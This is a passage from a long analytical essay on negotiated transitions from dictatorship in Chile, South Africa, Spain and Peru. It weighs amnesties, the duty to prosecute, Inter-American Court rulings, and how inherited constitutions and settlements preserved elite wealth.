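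Defenders argue that a concession made under threat does not endorse the other side's claim, just as a person who hands a robber her purse does not admit that it was his. Aylwin accepted that Pinochet's constitution was in force without accepting that it was legitimate, and Mahomed upheld amnesty for people who he thought deserved punishment. The robbery comparison works for a bare surrender, but many compromises involve more than that. The philosopher Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, writes that in a full compromise each side makes concessions that express recognition of the other's point of view, and that the clearest cases of compromise are free of coercion. If the regime extracted the terms by force, defenders can say that the opposition conceded nothing about right and wrong, but they cannot also praise the deal as one in which each side recognized the other's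 point of view.

Weinstock makes a related distinction between a compromise, which combines parts of each side's position, and what he calls settling, in which the outcome reflects only the difference in power. South Africa's amnesty has some features of a compromise, since perpetrators got immunity and the public got their confessions. Murphy reports that the political theorist Jonathan Allen uses the truth commission to illustrate a principled compromise for similar reasons. Chile's amnesty, which the junta decreed for its own agents, reflected only the regime's power.

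### When a compromise is rotten

Defenders of bargaining need to explain what they would refuse to sign, since almost any surrender avoids some fighting. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) rejects as rotten any agreement "to establish or maintain" an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human. He considers everything else negotiable, including a great deal of injustice, and holds that a peace can be justified without being just.

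By this test, the main agreements in Spain and South Africa were not rotten, because they helped end the dictatorship and white rule even though they left unjust things in place. The Chilean opposition's acceptance of Pinochet's rules similarly helped remove him from the presidency. Margalit considers the 1938 Munich agreement rotten mainly because Hitler signed it, and Hitler's racism denied that all people share a common humanity. South Africa's settlement differs from Munich, although apartheid's leaders also ranked people by race, because De Klerk signed away his party's racial monopoly, whereas Munich gave Hitler territory and left his regime in power. According to Commonweal's review of his book, Margalit does not treat all inhuman regimes as equally bad, and finds a compromise with Stalin's Soviet Union more acceptable than one with Hitler.

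An agreement is harder to judge when it ends most of the cruelty but leaves the people who carried it out in their jobs. Spain's agreement did this if Blanca Serra's account of torture after the 1977 amnesty is true. Margalit's definition requires torture to be a permanent feature of the new state, and leaving the police unpurged did not make it one, though that would have been little comfort to a prisoner being tortured in 1980.

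Margalit's test case is slavery in the United States. The framers of the constitution allowed the import of slaves until 1808. James Madison defended that clause by pointing out that under the old arrangements the trade could have gone on forever. Defenders of negotiated transitions usually argue the same way, by comparing the agreement with what would have happened without it. Margalit considers this comparison insufficient. He holds that nobody may agree to leave people under systematic cruelty and humiliation for longer than a generation, because others may not sacrifice a person's life for their descendants' happiness.

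He allows one exception, for a deal that is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty. Applying it requires predicting what would happen without the deal, which brings back the comparison he had just limited. In the lectures, he thought the union had probably undermined slavery more than it helped maintain it, but he said the final verdict on the constitution depended on what the framers could reasonably have foreseen. In 2009 he said that recognizing slavery had made the constitution rotten.

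The generation limit concerns how long cruelty lasts, so it does not set a deadline for trials or directly settle the question of inherited land. A family that is poor because soldiers took its farm suffers an injustice, but whether its members are also being treated as less than human depends on how they live and how the state deals with them.

### How long the promise binds

Margalit uses a thought experiment to explain what people owe to an unjust agreement once they have signed it. An aggressor has seized two provinces from a neighboring nation. In the first, Bread, its soldiers oppress a large population. The second, Butter, is nearly empty but contains the victim nation's most important shrine and possibly natural gas. Justice requires the return of both, though only the oppression in Bread would justify a war. The aggressor offers to return one province if the victim permanently gives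 up its claim to the other.

Choosing Butter would be rotten, because it would abandon the people in Bread. Choosing Bread is merely "shabby", but Margalit thinks a government that does so must keep its word and stop seeking Butter, even by peaceful means. He thinks the promise also binds later generations, because peace agreements are worth little if people treat them as pauses in the conflict. He acknowledges the opposite intuition, that keeping a promise to a bully matters less than recovering what is rightfully yours.

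In the transitions, ending arbitrary rule while leaving fortunes and estates alone is like recovering Bread and giving up Butter. Margalit's argument also helps with the commitment problem. If an opposition announces that it will revisit every concession once the army is weak, the regime has good reason not to hand over power. A norm of keeping even shabby peace agreements makes the promise of 30 more believable.

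However, the norm covers only what the parties promised. Chile's Concertación promised in its programme to repeal the amnesty, so it could hardly have owed Pinochet a duty to preserve it. South Africa's property clause expressly permits land reform, so landowners cannot treat it as a promise against reform. Spain's parties passed the amnesty together, which comes closer to Margalit's case. But a Spanish policeman who invokes the amnesty for torture is relying on that promise, since he never had a right to torture.

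The Los Angeles Times commentary *Settling Scores With a Past That Should Never Have Existed*, written while Pinochet was under arrest in London, raised the legal idea that agreements hold only while the conditions behind them last, and the question of whether the conditions behind the Latin American bargains still did. Negotiators can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing an end date into the agreement. A regime that accepts a five-year guarantee knows how long it will last, and its opponents can later recover what they conceded without breaking their word.

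### Whether bargaining rewards threats

In the worked example, the regime receives 30 only because it can fight. It can get a better settlement by becoming more dangerous. Suppose it trains a more brutal police force, which raises the opposition's cost of fighting from 30 to 40. Fighting is now worth nothing to the opposition, and an equal division of the gains from peace gives the regime 65 instead of 60. Bluffing can also help the regime. If the opposition wrongly believes that the regime's chance of winning is 0.7, it will again value fighting at nothing and may settle for less. Margalit notes that each side can rationally fake strength and hide weakness, even at the risk of war.

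A regime can gain from the threat of force without shooting anyone. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) includes the latent use of force among the ways of driving a bargain. Pinochet put his troops on alert in 1990 partly to protect his family's money, exploiting the same danger that discouraged trials. Officers elsewhere can learn from such episodes that threats work, which is the incentive Gauthier warned about.

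Defenders reply that a ruler who negotiates his way out usually gives up far more than he keeps. A dictator who had nearly everything and leaves with, say, 30 percent is not getting an attractive reward for ruling badly. This answers the charge that bargaining makes dictatorship worthwhile, but not the more specific complaint that, among rulers who leave, those who can do the most harm get the best terms.

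Defenders also argue that the threat exists whether or not anyone bargains. If an opposition refuses to talk, the army is still in its barracks and the prisoners are still in their cells, and a ruler who expects prison even if he steps down peacefully has a strong reason to stay in power. Still, the prospect of prison might deter some officers from seizing power. An opposition leader facing an established dictatorship is too late to prevent the seizure, so the defenders' argument works well for him. It is less convincing for a foreign government or an international court, whose decisions influence what future coup leaders expect.

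A party can bargain from the existing balance of power while also trying to change it. If strikes and sanctions raise the regime's expected losses from fighting from 30 to 50, fighting is worth only 10 to it, and it should accept much less in a settlement. The ANC used mass protest in this way after the talks stalled in 1992. In the model, a strike and a massacre both simply change the other side's expected losses, but negotiators can treat them differently by refusing to make concessions in return for violence committed after talks begin.

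A cut-off date in the past is meant to make clear to officers that an amnesty will not protect them if they commit new crimes. This works only if the date is not moved later, and the people it excludes may also be dangerous. South Africa's parliament extended its cut-off, which allowed people who had committed political violence in the last months before the 1994 election to apply for amnesty too.

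## The objection that grave crimes may not be traded away

Those who defend bargaining treat immunity as a concession and ask whether peace was worth it. Many human rights lawyers, and many relatives of the dead, reply that the negotiators had no right to make that concession. On this view, a party leader may give up cabinet posts or a favourable voting system on his party's behalf, but not a stranger's claim to see her torturer tried.

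### Whose claim it is

Suppose a policeman tortured two prisoners, and one of them later led the opposition's team in the talks. That negotiator may forgive what was done to him, but not what was done to the other prisoner, even if he leads the largest party in the country. A vote does not obviously help either, because if 99 of a hundred victims preferred an amnesty, the last one would still not have agreed to it. Bohl (2006), in *Breaking the Rules of Transitional Justice*, quotes a participant at a conference on state crimes who said it was "not the prerogative of the many to forgive" crimes against the few.

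José Zalaquett, a Chilean human rights lawyer who later served on the Rettig commission, thought that any policy on past crimes should reflect the will of the people, for instance through a referendum. The American lawyer Diane Orentlicher, in *Settling Accounts* (1991), found this troubling because victims usually belong to politically weak groups, and she thought a majority should not decide whether the law protects them.

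Yet the claim cannot be the victim's property. If it were, she could sell it, and a torturer with money or armed friends could buy it or force her to give it up. Most legal systems prosecute murder whether or not the victim's family wants a trial, and drop cases the family wants to pursue when the evidence is weak. A more defensible view is that the state owes each victim an honest investigation, and a prosecution where the evidence supports one, and that it owes the public the same for separate reasons. Neither the victim nor the public can waive the duty owed to the other.

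### The duty to prosecute

Orentlicher argued that international law already contained such a duty. She relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the American and European human rights conventions. None of these treaties expressly requires states to prosecute, but each requires them to secure rights such as life and freedom from torture. She argued that authoritative interpretations had derived from this a duty to investigate torture, unlawful killings and disappearances, and to prosecute where the evidence allows. She also argued that a state that leaves repeated or notorious crimes of this kind wholly unpunished breaches customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them out of a sense of legal obligation. A new government inherits these duties from the old one.

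Her reasons mostly concern the future. If mass murder goes unpunished, people have little reason to believe that the law binds the powerful, and an amnesty granted to appease the army confirms that soldiers can veto what civilians decide. She also thought an international rule would help weak governments, because a president who prosecutes under a treaty can tell the generals that he has no choice, and may look less vengeful than one who chooses to prosecute. Dinah PoKempner, who was general counsel of Human Rights Watch but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Transitional Justice and Judicial Activism Symposium* (2015) that a recognised duty to prosecute makes impunity more damaging to a government's reputation and so adds pressure for other reforms.

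Orentlicher did not expect governments to pursue prosecutions to the point of their own collapse. She compared Greece, where military rule ended in 1974, with Argentina, where it ended in 1983. Greece gave private complainants six months to file cases against senior officials and three months to file against everyone else. The resulting torture trials caused discontent, but the government could manage it. Argentina tried nine former junta members, but its prosecutions dragged on and spread to mid-level officers, some of whom rebelled. The government then passed two laws that protected most of them. She concluded that a limited programme of trials would satisfy the duty to prosecute if it reached the people most responsible or the most notorious crimes.

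This makes her rule workable, but the rule no longer follows from the moral argument. Trying nine commanders may deter the next junta, but a woman tortured by a sergeant still won't see him tried. Anyone who thinks every victim has an inalienable claim to a trial must reject exemplary trials as well as amnesties. The duty to prosecute that Orentlicher defends upholds the authority of the law, and most victims benefit from it only in the way other citizens do.

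Carlos Nino, who had advised Argentina's president during the trials, replied to Orentlicher in *The duty to punish past abuses of human rights put into context*. He thought the Argentine case called for heavy qualifications to her conclusions, and he doubted that a general duty would do good in Uruguay or Chile if it ignored their circumstances. Miles Jackson identified a weakness in the duty's legal basis. Customary law depends on what states do, and they have granted so many amnesties in times of crisis that their practice seems to contradict any duty to prosecute crimes against humanity. He proposed borrowing the emergency clauses of human rights treaties, so that an amnesty granted in a real public emergency would count as an exception to the duty instead of as evidence against it. Orentlicher had already seen that an army could create the emergency and then benefit from the excuse.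 She returned to the subject in 2007 in *‘Settling Accounts’ Revisited*, whose subtitle refers to reconciling global norms with local agency.

### How the Inter-American Court reached invalidity

On the night of 3 November 1991, six masked men burst into a party held to raise money for building repairs in Barrios Altos, a neighbourhood of Lima. They made the guests lie on the floor and shot them, killing 15 and seriously wounding four. Investigators linked the gunmen to an army death squad. In April 1995 Judge Antonia Saquicuray opened a formal investigation. In the early hours of 14 June, without public debate, Peru's Congress passed an amnesty for human rights violations committed since 1980. Saquicuray refused to apply it. Congress then passed a second law forbidding judges to review the first. A higher court closed the case and ordered an inquiry into her conduct.

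The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Case of Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001) after Alberto Fujimori's government had fallen and its successor had admitted responsibility. The judges started from the American Convention on Human Rights, which entitles people to a hearing before a judge (Article 8) and to judicial protection of their basic rights (Article 25). They found that Peru's amnesty laws denied both to the survivors and the victims' families. The laws also prevented the investigation and punishment that the state needed to carry out to ensure those rights (Article 1). By adopting them, Peru had failed in its duty to bring its legislation into line with the Convention (Article 2).

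Peru had therefore broken a treaty, which would ordinarily oblige it to repeal the laws, but the judges went further. They held that the laws were manifestly incompatible with the Convention and so "lack legal effect", both in this case and in similar cases in Peru. *Prohibition of Amnesties by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* calls this a "radically monist approach", meaning that it treats international and national law as a single system, in which a treaty can deprive a statute of legal effect even if parliament has never repealed it.

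Peru did not contest the case, so nobody defended the amnesty before the judges. The wording of the judgment also varies in scope. One paragraph rejects "all amnesty provisions" for torture, unlawful executions and disappearances, while the paragraphs explaining why the laws are void concern self-amnesties, which rulers make for their own benefit. The *Concurring Opinion of Judge Sergio García Ramírez* (2001) distinguishes these from amnesties that come out of a peace process with democratic support. In his view, even those amnesties should leave the most serious acts open to punishment.

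Five years later Chile did defend itself. According to the case summary *Almonacid Arellano et al. v. Chile*, Luis Almonacid Arellano's captors arrested him at his home in Rancagua on 16 September 1973 and shot him as he walked to the police truck. He died the next day. In 1996 a civilian court charged one man with the murder and another as an accomplice, but the Supreme Court transferred the case to a military court, which closed it under the 1978 amnesty. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recorded that the military judges wrote that amnesty could to some extent "do without justice in order to achieve social peace". A military appeal court added that Chile had accepted the relevant treaties only in 1989 and 1990, so they could not apply to an earlier amnesty.

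Chile's government told the Inter-American Court that it was not responsible for the dictatorship's amnesty decree, and that the Rettig commission had already acknowledged the killing. The court ruled against Chile in 2006. It found that the murder was part of a systematic attack on civilians, which made it a crime against humanity even in 1973, and that no state may grant amnesty for such crimes. The court judged Chile on what its courts and Congress had done since 1990, so it did not have to hold the state liable for the killing itself. Chile had breached the Convention by keeping the decree in its law, even though its judges had recently declined to apply it in several cases. The court also based its reasoning on the decree's purpose rather than on who had issued it, which extended the reasoning beyond self-amnesties.

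The ruling also gave national judges the task of checking domestic laws against the Convention. CEJIL's *Almonacid Arellano y otros*, a summary by a human rights organisation that litigates before the court, describes the ruling's standards on this "conventionality control". The task was important in Chile because Congress had done so little about the decree. By 2006 members had introduced six bills on it, one of which would have extended the amnesty to March 1990. Five had failed, and the sixth was new.

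### Reasons a victim could accept

In an essay on truth commissions published in 2000, the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson accepted that an amnesty sacrifices justice by forgoing trials. They argued that the sacrifice must be justified to the people who bear it, with moral reasons that people on every side could accept if they wanted fair terms for living together. The truth commission's own process must also put those reasons into practice.

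A minister who tells a widow that renewed fighting would have killed other women's husbands has given her a reason for an amnesty that she could recognise, even if it does not persuade her. If he says only that the generals would not have signed otherwise, he has passed on a threat. Pinochet's amnesty decree does not meet the standard of giving victims such a reason, because it placed the burden on them and gave them no part in the process. South Africa's hearings come much closer, since perpetrators had to disclose what they had done and victims could question them.

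But the widow may still reject a reason that she could accept. The Biko and Mxenge families knew the arguments for South Africa's amnesty and challenged it in court. Gutmann and Thompson's test rules out some of the excuses negotiators might give, but other people still decide what a reasonable victim would say.

In *Necessary Evils*, the lawyer Mark Freeman defends amnesty as a last resort, and he too argues from human rights. Where the threat of prosecution endangers public security on a mass scale, he would put the right to life first. He adds that impunity is worst during war and tyranny, when hardly anyone can bring a killer to court. Prosecution remains his default, but he rejects fixed "red lines" and would weigh several public interests in each case. He reports that when he asks students to rank the goods that would best prevent new atrocities, as he has for years, public security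 always comes first.

That classroom result shows how highly people value security, but not whether an amnesty provides it. Freeman himself writes that there is "much less empirical certainty" about the benefits of amnesties than many of their defenders admit. Governments can also decide too soon that they have no alternative to forgoing prosecution. Officials in the Philippines said that prosecuting crimes committed under Ferdinand Marcos would have been political suicide for his successor, Corazon Aquino. Orentlicher replied that Aquino was strong enough to act in her first months, and that sparing the army had not protected her from seven coup attempts in five years.

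### What international law now forbids

Legal opinion changed quickly. In the 1970s human rights campaigners in Latin America demanded amnesties for political prisoners, much as Spain's opposition did. In 1983 a United Nations body asked the French magistrate Louis Joinet to study how amnesty laws could help safeguard human rights. Freeman recounts that eight years later the same body asked Joinet for a study that it expected to show how amnesty laws contributed to impunity.

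International law now sets some fairly clear limits on amnesties. States that have joined the torture convention must submit cases of torture to their prosecuting authorities, and the Genocide Convention requires states to punish genocide. Under the Inter-American Court's rulings, a regime cannot validly grant amnesty to its own agents for torture, unlawful executions or disappearances. One country's amnesty also does not bind the International Criminal Court or the courts of other countries, and Pinochet was arrested in London despite Chile's amnesty. Spain's courts, which are outside the Inter-American system, still refuse to try torture committed under Franco.

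No treaty prohibits amnesties altogether. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions encourages the widest possible amnesty for people who took part in a civil war, once it has ended, although this is usually read to exclude war crimes. Whether customary international law requires every state to prosecute crimes against humanity remains disputed, for the reason Jackson gave.

Judges have given democratic approval of amnesties less weight than its advocates hoped. Uruguayans voted in 1989 and 2009 to keep a law that shielded soldiers from prosecution, but in 2011 the Inter-American Court held in *Gelman v. Uruguay* that the votes could not make it valid. Judges have been more open to amnesties that come with conditions or another form of accountability. In *Marguš v. Croatia* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights noted a growing tendency to regard amnesties for grave abuses as unacceptable,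 but left open possible exceptions where there was a reconciliation process or compensation for victims. In 2020, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court described the law on amnesties as still developing.

The legal standing of South Africa's conditional amnesty is therefore uncertain. Freeman points out that it contradicts the UN Secretariat's later view, yet even lawyers who oppose amnesties grudgingly acknowledge what the truth commission achieved. International judges have mostly dealt with much cruder amnesty laws, so their broadest statements are a poor guide to how they would treat an amnesty that required individual confessions.

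Peru has since shown how much these rulings depend on national institutions. In July 2025 the president of the Inter-American Court ordered Peru to suspend a bill granting amnesty to soldiers, police and members of self-defence groups for crimes during the conflict of 1980 to 2000. President Dina Boluarte signed it into law the following month. The Court can rule that such a law has no effect, but it relies on Peruvian judges to refuse to apply it, as Saquicuray did in 1995.

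### Waiving a claim and overriding it

Elected governments often set aside individual claims, for example by letting time limits expire or by taking private land for roads. When a government takes land for a road, it compensates the owner because it has overridden a right that she held and did not give up.

An amnesty can be understood in the same way. *Can Justice be Traded for Democracy?* (Foxcroft 2017) reports that Patricio Aylwin told the researcher he had made a clear choice not to seek justice for the old regime's crimes, because he saw no other way to guarantee democracy. His election gave him authority to judge the danger to democracy for the whole country, but not to consent on behalf of the victims' relatives. If the danger was real, he may have been justified in overriding their claims, but the state still owed them something and had to reconsider those claims once the danger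 had passed.

Governments that forgo trials most often offer truth instead. Orentlicher valued official inquiries but argued that they could not replace trials, because a state that uses them this way concedes that its courts are powerless against the worst crimes. Bohl likewise accepts truth commissions only as a supplement to prosecution, and in *Almonacid Arellano* the Inter-American Court held that the Rettig report did not fulfil Chile's duty to prosecute. Mahomed argued in AZAPO that a right to prosecute is worth little without evidence. That argument has force where an amnesty requires killers to disclose what they know, but it does not help defend Chile's decree, which required nothing of them.

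Reparation acknowledges the victim and may help support her, but usually taxpayers fund it and the torturer faces no penalty. On civil claims, a conditional amnesty can be harsher on victims than a self-amnesty. Peru told the Inter-American Commission that its amnesty laws still let victims sue for damages, whereas a successful amnesty applicant in South Africa was protected from civil claims as well as prosecution. A later trial comes closest to giving the victim what she lost, provided that she, the witnesses and the accused live long enough.

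Later trials are what an outgoing regime most wants to rule out. Orentlicher noted that the legal excuse of emergency lasts only as long as the emergency, so it could justify delaying prosecutions but hardly barring them permanently. Yet officers who expect to be tried in ten years have a reason to keep control of the army until then. The permanence of an amnesty therefore persuades them to leave, but it is also the hardest part to justify to their victims. Negotiators can narrow the conflict by excluding the gravest crimes, or the commanders who ordered them, from the amnesty, but they may need those commanders' agreement.

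## The objection that the settlements locked in unjust wealth and power

Several critics think amnesty was a smaller concession than letting people keep their property. An amnesty protects people who committed crimes, and its direct effect ends when the last of them dies. Far more people gained from the old regimes without breaking any law, and they kept farms, shares and houses that they could leave to their children.

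### The people who benefited from apartheid

Mamdani, a Ugandan scholar of politics and anthropology, was in the audience in Cape Town when the truth commission questioned De Klerk, the former president. De Klerk read out a list of apartheid's wrongs and took responsibility for them. The commissioners were more interested in whether he had known about or authorised particular murders and acts of torture.

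The 1995 Act defined gross violations as killing, abduction, torture or "severe ill-treatment", which the commission took to mean harm to an individual's body. The commission accepted an estimate that the state had forcibly moved 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1982, but said that these removals "may not have been 'gross' as defined by the Act". Its prison hearings also left out people jailed under the pass laws, which controlled where black South Africans could live and work. The commission itself found that these people had made up as many as one in four prisoners in the 1960s and 1970s. In the end, the commission listed more than 20,000 victims and recommended reparations only for them.

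As a result, Mamdani argues, most white South Africans could conclude that apartheid's crimes had little to do with them. He thinks the commission should have taught them that every white person had benefited, whatever their politics, through the schools they attended, the jobs they held and the cheap labour they employed. A woman who went to a well-funded white school in 1970 benefited without committing a crime, so she had nothing to confess. She may still owe something to people whose schools the state kept poor, and a government can collect that through taxes without putting her on trial.

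The commission gave some attention to those who had profited from apartheid. It held hearings on business, and its 1998 report suggested a wealth tax as one way for them to contribute, but parliament never enacted one. A 2025 opinion article, allAfrica's *The Truth and Reconciliation Commission Was Never About Justice*, extends the complaint to the Khampepe inquiry into the missing prosecutions, arguing that the inquiry will benefit only people whose friends and relatives the security forces killed.

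Mamdani nevertheless defends the political settlement. He argues that neither side had won, and that ending the conflict required the agreement of the same leaders a court would have tried. In his view, critics who say the negotiators should have delivered social justice are asking for the results of a revolution that did not happen. But he thinks it was reasonable to expect social justice soon afterwards, and objects that the settlement made it harder to achieve.

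His most specific example comes from local government, where white residents kept a veto after the first free elections. Voters chose 40 per cent of each council from party lists and 60 per cent from wards. Historically black areas could have no more than half of the wards, which left the other areas with at least 30 per cent of the council's seats. Passing a budget took a two-thirds majority, so councillors with slightly more than a third of the seats could block it. If the parties that white residents supported won that 30 per cent and a tenth of the list seats (another 4 per cent), they had enough seats to do so. These rules lasted until the municipal elections of December 2000.

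Mamdani also objects that the negotiators protected private property as a fundamental right but left the return of land outside the bill of rights. That was true of the interim constitution, but the elected Constitutional Assembly later moved restitution into the property clause of the bill of rights, correcting part of what he criticises.

### The economic talks in South Africa

Sampie Terreblanche, an economist at Stellenbosch University, argued that the decisive concessions were made outside the constitutional negotiations. From 1990, he wrote, Mandela met the mining magnate Harry Oppenheimer regularly for lunch or dinner, while leading members of the ANC met the main mining and energy companies at Oppenheimer's estate. As more executives joined, the meetings moved to the Development Bank of Southern Africa, where they took place at night. *The New South Africa's original 'State Capture'*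 (2018), an extract from his book on the website Africa Is a Country, calls the result an "elite compromise" that ruled out comprehensive redistribution. White-owned companies kept their position, and in return a new black elite would have lucrative opportunities to join them.

Terreblanche supported this account with a change in the ANC's policy documents. Until early 1992 they called for "growth through redistribution", but the programme the party published that May left the phrase out. In November 1993 the council preparing the transition sought an $850 million loan from the International Monetary Fund and signed a statement of economic policy that he read as a commitment to free markets. The elected government adopted a programme of budget restraint and open trade in 1996.

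Terreblanche took part in preliminary talks from 1987 to 1989 but not in the negotiations of 1990 to 1994, so his account of the private meetings is second-hand. The change of policy is documented, but it does not prove that a secret bargain caused it. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and governments on several continents were abandoning state planning for reasons unrelated to Oppenheimer. Vishnu Padayachee, a development economist, and Robert van Niekerk, a professor of public governance, drew on 35 interviews with people who helped make the ANC's policy and concluded that the party was outmanoeuvred more than it sold out. According to The Conversation's *Economic policy remains hotly contested in South Africa*, they found that the party had few economists and rejected the advice of a research group it had commissioned. Thabo Mbeki and Trevor Manuel, who led economic policy in the 1990s,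 maintain that they had no alternative.

Some critics of Mandela's compromises came from inside the ANC. The Conversation's *Why South Africa should undo Mandela’s economic deals* names Winnie Madikizela-Mandela and the former minister Ronnie Kasrils among them. In a passage in The New Inquiry, Kasrils says he made "a dire error" by leaving economic issues to the ANC's experts.

Even if Terreblanche was right about the meetings, an understanding reached over dinner could not legally bind parliament. He claimed that the compromise fixed taxation and spending and so left the new government unable to redistribute. But in *The co-optation of the African National Congress*, Terreblanche (2018) also blamed leaders within the ANC government for rejecting a wealth tax, and urged the country to revisit that decision. If the country could revisit it, the settlement had not removed the power to redistribute.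 Cornell (2013) notes that Terreblanche did not want to deny the settlement's accomplishments.

### Chile's protected domains of power

In Chile, the economic and political protections were written down. The sociologist Manuel Antonio Garretón called them "authoritarian enclaves", pieces of the dictatorship that survived within the new democracy. J. Samuel Valenzuela, another sociologist, thought the name misleading because an enclave is cut off from its surroundings, whereas these powers were central to Chilean politics. His *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (1990), written nine months after Aylwin took office, divides these powers into two main kinds.

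Tutelary powers give unelected people general oversight of an elected government. The Chilean constitution, for example, made the armed forces guarantors of the institutional order but never explained what that allowed them to do. In August 1989 Pinochet gave his own interpretation in a speech listing many policies civilians would have to follow, including leaving the amnesty unchanged. As army commander he then set up an advisory committee, with about 50 staff, to monitor every area of national policy.

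Reserved domains remove particular subjects from elected politicians' control. In Chile, the military budget could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms, and civilians had no say over officers' training and almost none over their promotion. The outgoing government had appointed about half of the Supreme Court and all but 16 of the country's 325 mayors. It also gave tenure to civil servants, including temporary ones, and barred Congress from investigating former officials for misconduct.

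Established democracies also keep some decisions away from elected politicians, as the United States does with its independent central bank. Valenzuela distinguished arrangements that representatives of the public agree to from those they accept because soldiers or investors threaten to destabilise the country. By that test, Chile's autonomous central bank, which Pinochet's government created just before leaving power, began as a reserved domain. It is still autonomous, and later governments of both left and right have accepted it, so an institution imposed by a dictatorship can gain democratic support.

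Valenzuela argued that a country has to make two transitions, first to an elected government and then to a democracy in which that government can govern. The guarantees that ease the first transition can obstruct the second, so democrats may later have to undo what they agreed to. He warned against mistaking a lack of conflict for success, since a government may survive only because its leaders avoid challenging anyone powerful.

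He also expected that such protections could not be maintained in the long run without the threat of a coup, but in Chile they outlasted it. By 2000 Pinochet had lost his command and few Chileans feared another coup, yet the appointed senators stayed until 2005 and the two-seat electoral system until 2015. The parties that gained from those rules had enough votes to keep them without the army's help.

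### Whether an inherited constitution reduces redistribution

The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo looked for the same pattern worldwide in "Gaming Democracy" (2013). Democracies often redistribute no more than dictatorships, although many scholars had expected them to narrow inequality because poorer voters outnumber richer ones and can vote to tax them. Albertus and Menaldo attributed this shortfall to the terms on which the old elite left power.

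They observed that dictators are dangerous to the rich as well as the poor. A ruler unrestrained by independent courts may seize a landowner's estate or a banker's company. Wealthy people may therefore prefer democracy if they can first write rules that make redistribution difficult. On this account, a holdover constitution protects the old elite from both voters and the next dictator.

The study used data on countries around the world from 1972 to 2008 and measured redistribution in three ways, which Albertus and Menaldo describe as:

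- government spending on education, health and housing;
- spending on welfare and social insurance, such as pensions and unemployment benefits;
- taxes on income, profits and capital gains, which fall mainly on richer people.

On all three measures, democracy was associated with more redistribution only where the elite was politically weak during the transition, for example because it faced a revolution. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy did not operate under a constitution that the outgoing elite had written.

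The book that followed in 2018 used a similar method over a longer period, comparing each country with its own past. Suppose, with invented figures, that income taxes raise 5 per cent of national income under two dictatorships. One country becomes a democracy under the dictator's constitution and its taxes rise to 6 per cent, while the other writes a new constitution and its taxes rise to 8 per cent. The increase is two percentage points larger in the country with the new constitution. Comparing increases removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography. The calculations also adjust for events that affect every country in the same year, and for differences in income, population and mineral wealth.

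In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo used measures going back to 1900 and found that democracies with inherited constitutions consulted a narrower range of groups, let a smaller share of adults vote and distributed resources less equally than other democracies. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they acknowledged that the gap in taxation was "not huge". They thought capital mobility had made it harder for any government to tax the rich heavily, so democracies that wanted to redistribute relied more on spending.

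The main difficulty is separating the constitution's effect from that of the people who wrote it. Landowners strong enough to dictate a constitution are probably also strong enough to finance parties and buy newspapers. Redistribution would then be low even if the constitution had no effect of its own. The 2013 article used instrumental variables to address this, a technique that relies on an outside factor that affects the type of constitution. The technique works only if that factor affects redistribution solely through the constitution, which is hard to prove. The book itself mentions wealth, the media and old party networks as ways an elite can keep influence under a completely new constitution.

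The three measures also cover only part of the complaint about unjust property. They record annual government taxes and spending, so they would not show whether a family kept a farm that soldiers had seized on its behalf. Spain, for example, replaced the dictatorship's constitutional order in 1978 and then built a large welfare state, but left most of the regime's private fortunes alone.

### How many democracies inherited their constitutions

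Albertus and Menaldo calculated in *Democracies can tackle inequality* that 71 per cent of new democracies since 1800 began with a constitution written under a dictatorship. Their book gives a figure of 66 per cent, or 80 of the 122 transitions between 1800 and 2006. In 26 of those cases, the democracy later replaced the constitution.

The 80 cases are transitions, so a country that lost and regained democracy appears more than once. Argentina and Peru together account for ten. Spain is also included, though it replaced the inherited laws within about a year, while Chile worked under Pinochet's constitution for decades. The total therefore measures how often democracies start with the old regime's rules, but not how long those rules last or how much they restrict anyone.

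South Africa is the first example in the book's introduction, and Poplak repeats it as one of the typical cases in *Why the very DNA of most modern democracies is authoritarian in nature*, but it appears in neither column of the book's table. This is probably because the book's definition of a democracy requires that the party in power sometimes loses, and the ANC has led every government since 1994. The statistical results may therefore contain no evidence about South Africa as a democracy. Under the book's rule on constitutions, the 1993 interim constitution, which the last apartheid parliament passed, would count as inherited, and the elected assembly's 1996 constitution would count as its replacement.

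Scholars have also questioned whether the date of a constitution is the right thing to record. The political scientist Gabriel Negretto instead studies who took part in writing it. In a 2021 global study, he and Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer argued that a new constitution is most likely to strengthen liberal democracy when political elites with different bases of social support agree on it. A coding rule based on timing puts a constitution that a junta imposes in the same category as one it negotiates with the opposition if both come into force before the first free election. Such a rule would group South Africa's interim constitution, which the ANC helped write, with Pinochet's 1980 constitution, which the Chilean opposition at first refused to recognise.

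Albertus and Menaldo reply that their rule is cautious. They count a constitution as autocratic only if the old regime both drafted and adopted it during years of entirely authoritarian rule. Portugal's 1976 constitution, for example, counts as democratic even though it kept a military council with power over legislation. Misclassifying such cases should make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is. This answers the concern about constitutions they call democratic, but not the concern about negotiated texts they call autocratic.

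### Land, wealth and income since the transitions

In South Africa, the government's 2017 land audit found that whites, about 8 per cent of the population, owned 72 per cent of the farmland owned by individuals, while black Africans owned 4 per cent. The figures exclude land belonging to companies, trusts and the state. Using data up to 2017, the economists Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned about 86 per cent of household wealth. They found no sign that wealth had become less concentrated since apartheid ended.

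Incomes are also very unequal. The Gini index runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. In 2018 Albertus and Menaldo put South Africa's index above 63, higher than at the end of apartheid, and reported that black South Africans earned on average a sixth of what whites earned. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary, written after Jacob Zuma lost the presidency that year, claimed that whites were wealthier relative to the black majority than in 1994.

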